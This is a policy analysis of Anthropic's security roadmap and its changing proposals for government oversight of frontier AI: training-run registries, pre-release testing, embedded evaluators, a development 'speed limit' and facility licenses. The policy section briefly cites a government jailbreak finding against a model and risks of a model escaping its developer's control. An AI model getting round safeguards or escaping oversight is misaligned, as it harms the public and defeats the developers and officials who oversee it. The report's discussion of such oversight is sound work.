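| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Security recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Prevent opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Withstand well-funded groups, roughly RAND SL4 |
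| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research on extreme security; close monitoring of AI development | Roughly RAND SL4, with protection against leading states and malicious insiders |

SL4 is the fourth of five security levels for model weights defined by RAND, an American research organization. Anthropic recommends SL4 but says it cannot commit to it alone, because if one careful developer stopped to improve its security while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong safety case. If all its competitors have strong protections, it promises to delay those models until its own protections match theirs. The recommendations for the most capable models include the company's own chief executive among the insiders to guard against, whereas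 the 2025 change had left out sophisticated insiders altogether.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "They decide what is a good argument." In a second posting of the same critique, he also sees little in the Roadmap that would constrain the company. The criticism is partly right about the security of weights. Anthropic still commits to maintaining ASL-3, which is a real minimum, but it describes everything in the Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

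The Roadmap's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. That is several months after the date when Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research, the capability for which it recommends SL4. In a more ambitious project, Anthropic is testing how it could work on networks cut off from the outside world. In May 2026 it postponed the project's first phase by four and a half months to put more effort into general improvements, and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October the company had built a prototype and planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon, but had put off the matching physical security in favor of other work. The same archive lists a study of confidential computing throughout model development as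 a candidate project in February 2026, but by April Anthropic had chosen two others.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson describes a delay to the model's release, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to its training. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's "safety and security progress by January".

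## Government knowledge of training runs, model testing and facility licenses

When Anthropic delayed its next frontier model in November 2026, no federal law required the company to notify officials before a training run. Anthropic had proposed such a requirement three years earlier. Its leaders have changed their position several times since 2021 on what the government should know and what it should be able to stop.

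### Early proposals, 2021 to 2023

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, much as they track inflation or traffic. Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who later testified on export controls, and Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at the University of Cambridge. They suggested tracking who controls talent, data and computing power, so that officials would know which companies they might need to regulate. Officials could estimate the compute behind a system from the developer's research papers. A footnote limited them to information an ordinary customer could get, so they would learn nothing about a training run until the developer chose to publish something about it.

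Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (June 2023), a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, proposes a confidential government registry of large training runs. Developers would register each run before it began, and Anthropic suggested 10²⁶ operations as a plausible threshold. President Biden's executive order used the same number four months later. An entry could include the model's size, the total compute, the expected completion date, a safety plan and the procedures for halting the run.

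Registration would not have required anyone's approval, but Anthropic wanted outside testing to be a condition of releasing advanced systems. It also suggested that the government explore a registry of advanced AI chips and remote or on-site monitoring of developers. Of Anthropic's main policy documents, this one comes closest to proposing oversight of American data centers.

A month later, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked Congress to require models to pass safety tests before release. He also wanted tests at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers could deal with a dangerous capability before training went too far. He told senators that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". But he warned that the science of testing was in its infancy and recommended public funding for research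 on measurement.

### Transparency first

By 2025 Anthropic was asking for less, and its March submission to the White House focused on the government's own capacity to test models for national security risks. According to Wildeford's (2025) summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, Anthropic recommended that the government require tests before release once models reached ASL-3. That level came into use two months later, but Anthropic spent the next year supporting laws that require disclosure.

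The best known of these is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and regulators to be able to update the rules.

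Amodei later explained that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too unclear for good legislation, and that disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law. The argument is reasonable but fits poorly with his 2023 testimony, in which he asked for mandatory tests despite the same uncertainty. His other explanation, that transparency and export controls "felt like all that was possible" politically, better explains the change.

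### The June 2026 testing proposal

In June 2026 Amodei decided that disclosure was no longer enough. The main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Federal testing was still voluntary. According to King & Spalding, Executive Order 14409 allows companies to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release.

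Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) instead proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The example company would pass the compute threshold, but the rules might cover it only if its $1.2 billion of chips counted as research spending.

A covered developer would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a summary of the results when it released a significantly more capable model, and a broader risk report at least every six months. It would report any critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 15 days.

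The developer would also have to regularly hire an independent evaluator to read the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. Anthropic worried that companies would look for a lenient evaluator, so it suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

Anthropic offered several options for blocking dangerous models. Under the main one, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

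- The developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent arbitrary decisions, Congress could make the agency go to court, hold equally capable models to the same standard, and give developers a fast appeal. Congress could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk.

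Anthropic's framework is less strict than Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, but the framework does not require the evaluator to finish before a model is released. If Congress adopted the limit on the agency's own judgment, officials could not stop a model that an evaluator had wrongly cleared. The framework also omits the 2023 registry, so a developer would not have to announce a training run in advance.

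Anthropic acknowledges that its proposal depends on evaluators who mostly don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's on similar grounds, arguing that policymakers would still have to build most of what the system needs, including its measurement methods, thresholds and assessors.

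### Embedded evaluators and the speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei described embedded evaluators who would examine the processes that produce a model as well as the finished model. He compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. An evaluator who works on site can notice what the company left out of the documents that a twice-yearly visitor would rely on, but the company still makes the decisions. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

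Of the proposals by Anthropic's CEO, his November principles for legislation go furthest in covering model training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the fullest account of them.

| Principle | Reach into training |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses the risks whenever it begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally |
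| Testing and auditing | The government could block a training run or internal use, as well as a release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders observe safety practices and risk controls from inside the company |
| Speed limit | The company waits before using a much more capable model to build its successors |
| Pacing | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

The power to block training is the largest change from June. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

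The speed limit addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could get longer.

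Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods with a forecasting model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. That reasoning doesn't depend on the forecasting model, though the result does. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide "even an extra year or two". If he wants a year, most of it will have to come from the fifth principle, which is the vaguest.

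### Facility licenses compared in four cases

Anthropic's proposals put duties on developers. If every site with more than 20,000 H100s needed a facility license, for example, the license would put duties on whoever operates the building.

| Case | Facility license | June 2026 framework | November 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large site that only runs models | Covers the site | Covers the models if their developer meets the thresholds | Cover frontier models, not the site |
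| One training run across several small sites | Misses the run | Counts the run's total compute | Require a risk assessment at the start |
| Model used only inside the company | Covers the site, not the model | Requires reporting if the model is substantially riskier than released ones | Allow the government to block internal use |
| Site owned by a cloud provider | Binds the provider | Binds the developer | Bind the developer |

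A site with 50,000 H100s could run about 3,800 copies of a trillion-weight model. If the operator had downloaded that model from a Chinese developer, Anthropic's framework would impose no duties on the operator, and American officials would struggle to enforce the developer's duties. A licensing agency would at least know about the site and could set conditions on its use.

A developer could avoid the facility license by splitting a training run across several sites. Five sites with 10,000 H100s each would all fall below the limit. Even if slow connections between them reduced the speed by a fifth, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 72 days, compared with 58 at full speed. Counting sites with the same owner together would not prevent this, because the developer could rent from five owners. A compute threshold does not have this gap because it applies to the run's total operations,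 wherever they take place.

Internal use matters most for models that automate AI research, because a developer can benefit from them without ever selling them. In the June framework, Anthropic mentions internal deployment in the rules on reporting but not in the rules on blocking. A company could also use a model for months before the next risk report was due. The November principles close both gaps. A facility license would help little with overseeing internal use unless inspectors also learned what the chips were being used for.

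When a developer rents a site, the license would apply to the cloud provider, which may know little about its customer's work. Anthropic's rules would apply to the developer whichever provider it used, but unlike the know-your-customer proposal, they would not require providers to report suspicious customers.

One clear advantage of the license is that officials would not have to rely on the developer to reveal its activities. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It recommends compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Anthropic's framework covers the first two but not hardware, so officials who suspected a hidden run would have no list of sites to check. A registry of large sites would fill that gap without giving anyone the power to shut them down.

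Other companies were more open to licensing in 2023. Search Engine Journal reported that Microsoft proposed licensing requirements for both foundation models and infrastructure providers. OpenAI suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for powerful models, according to the compilation *AI labs' statements on governance*. Anthropic's main policy documents neither endorse nor reject facility licenses.

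In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems may come to look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that this may call for more aggressive regulation. He gave severe biological risk as an example, because attackers with biological weapons have a strong advantage over defenders. He named no specific measure and advised against legislating for that stage yet.

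### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the month Anthropic published its framework, the government used an export order to block Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without any such procedure, and Anthropic's models went offline. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the government cited a *jailbreak* of Fable 5, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the severity of the finding and argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The two sides then discussed a common technical method for evaluating jailbreaks, and the government lifted the order on June 30.

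The government had reason to take a jailbreak seriously. Amodei had just written that Mythos-class models could disrupt the financial system and critical infrastructure, and safeguards are of little use if attackers can get around them. An export order also works quickly, whereas a lawsuit might leave a dangerous model available for weeks. Anthropic's framework would address this delay by allowing temporary restrictions in an emergency, which would lapse if a court did not uphold them.

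Anthropic objected on grounds of consistency, arguing that if testers can jailbreak every frontier model to some degree, a jailbreak is no reason to single one out. Under Anthropic's framework, Fable 5 would have been assessed on whether it still posed a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards in place, and equally capable competitors would have faced the same test. Export law requires neither an independent evaluator nor equal treatment of competing models. The order therefore supports Anthropic's case for a defined procedure, whether or not officials were right about the jailbreak.

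### Regulatory capture or weak regulation?

Amodei acknowledges that his calls for regulation have brought accusations of *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. Testing and reporting cost money, and an established company can bear those costs more easily than a new competitor. The financial thresholds in the June framework address this concern well for small firms, which would be exempt. But a developer with little revenue that spent $900 million a year on research would also be exempt, and could train a dangerous model without any of the framework's duties.

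Safety advocates made the opposite charge in October, after Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

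The word "imminent" is narrower than "foreseeable and material", the phrase Anthropic had used in its June framework. A model that could help someone build a weapon over the following year poses a foreseeable risk, but a court might not call that risk imminent. The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Clark and Whittlestone had warned in 2021 that without active government involvement, industry might end up judging its own work.

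Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. This is plausible because officials used the June export order to block two models without having to prove an imminent disaster. They could lose that power if the bill replaced export controls on models rather than adding to them.

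Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as a version of the June framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft still sets the starting point for negotiation. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

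Amodei answered several of the complaints in his November essay. The draft would have overridden some state laws, but he wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agrees with both points but still calls Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.
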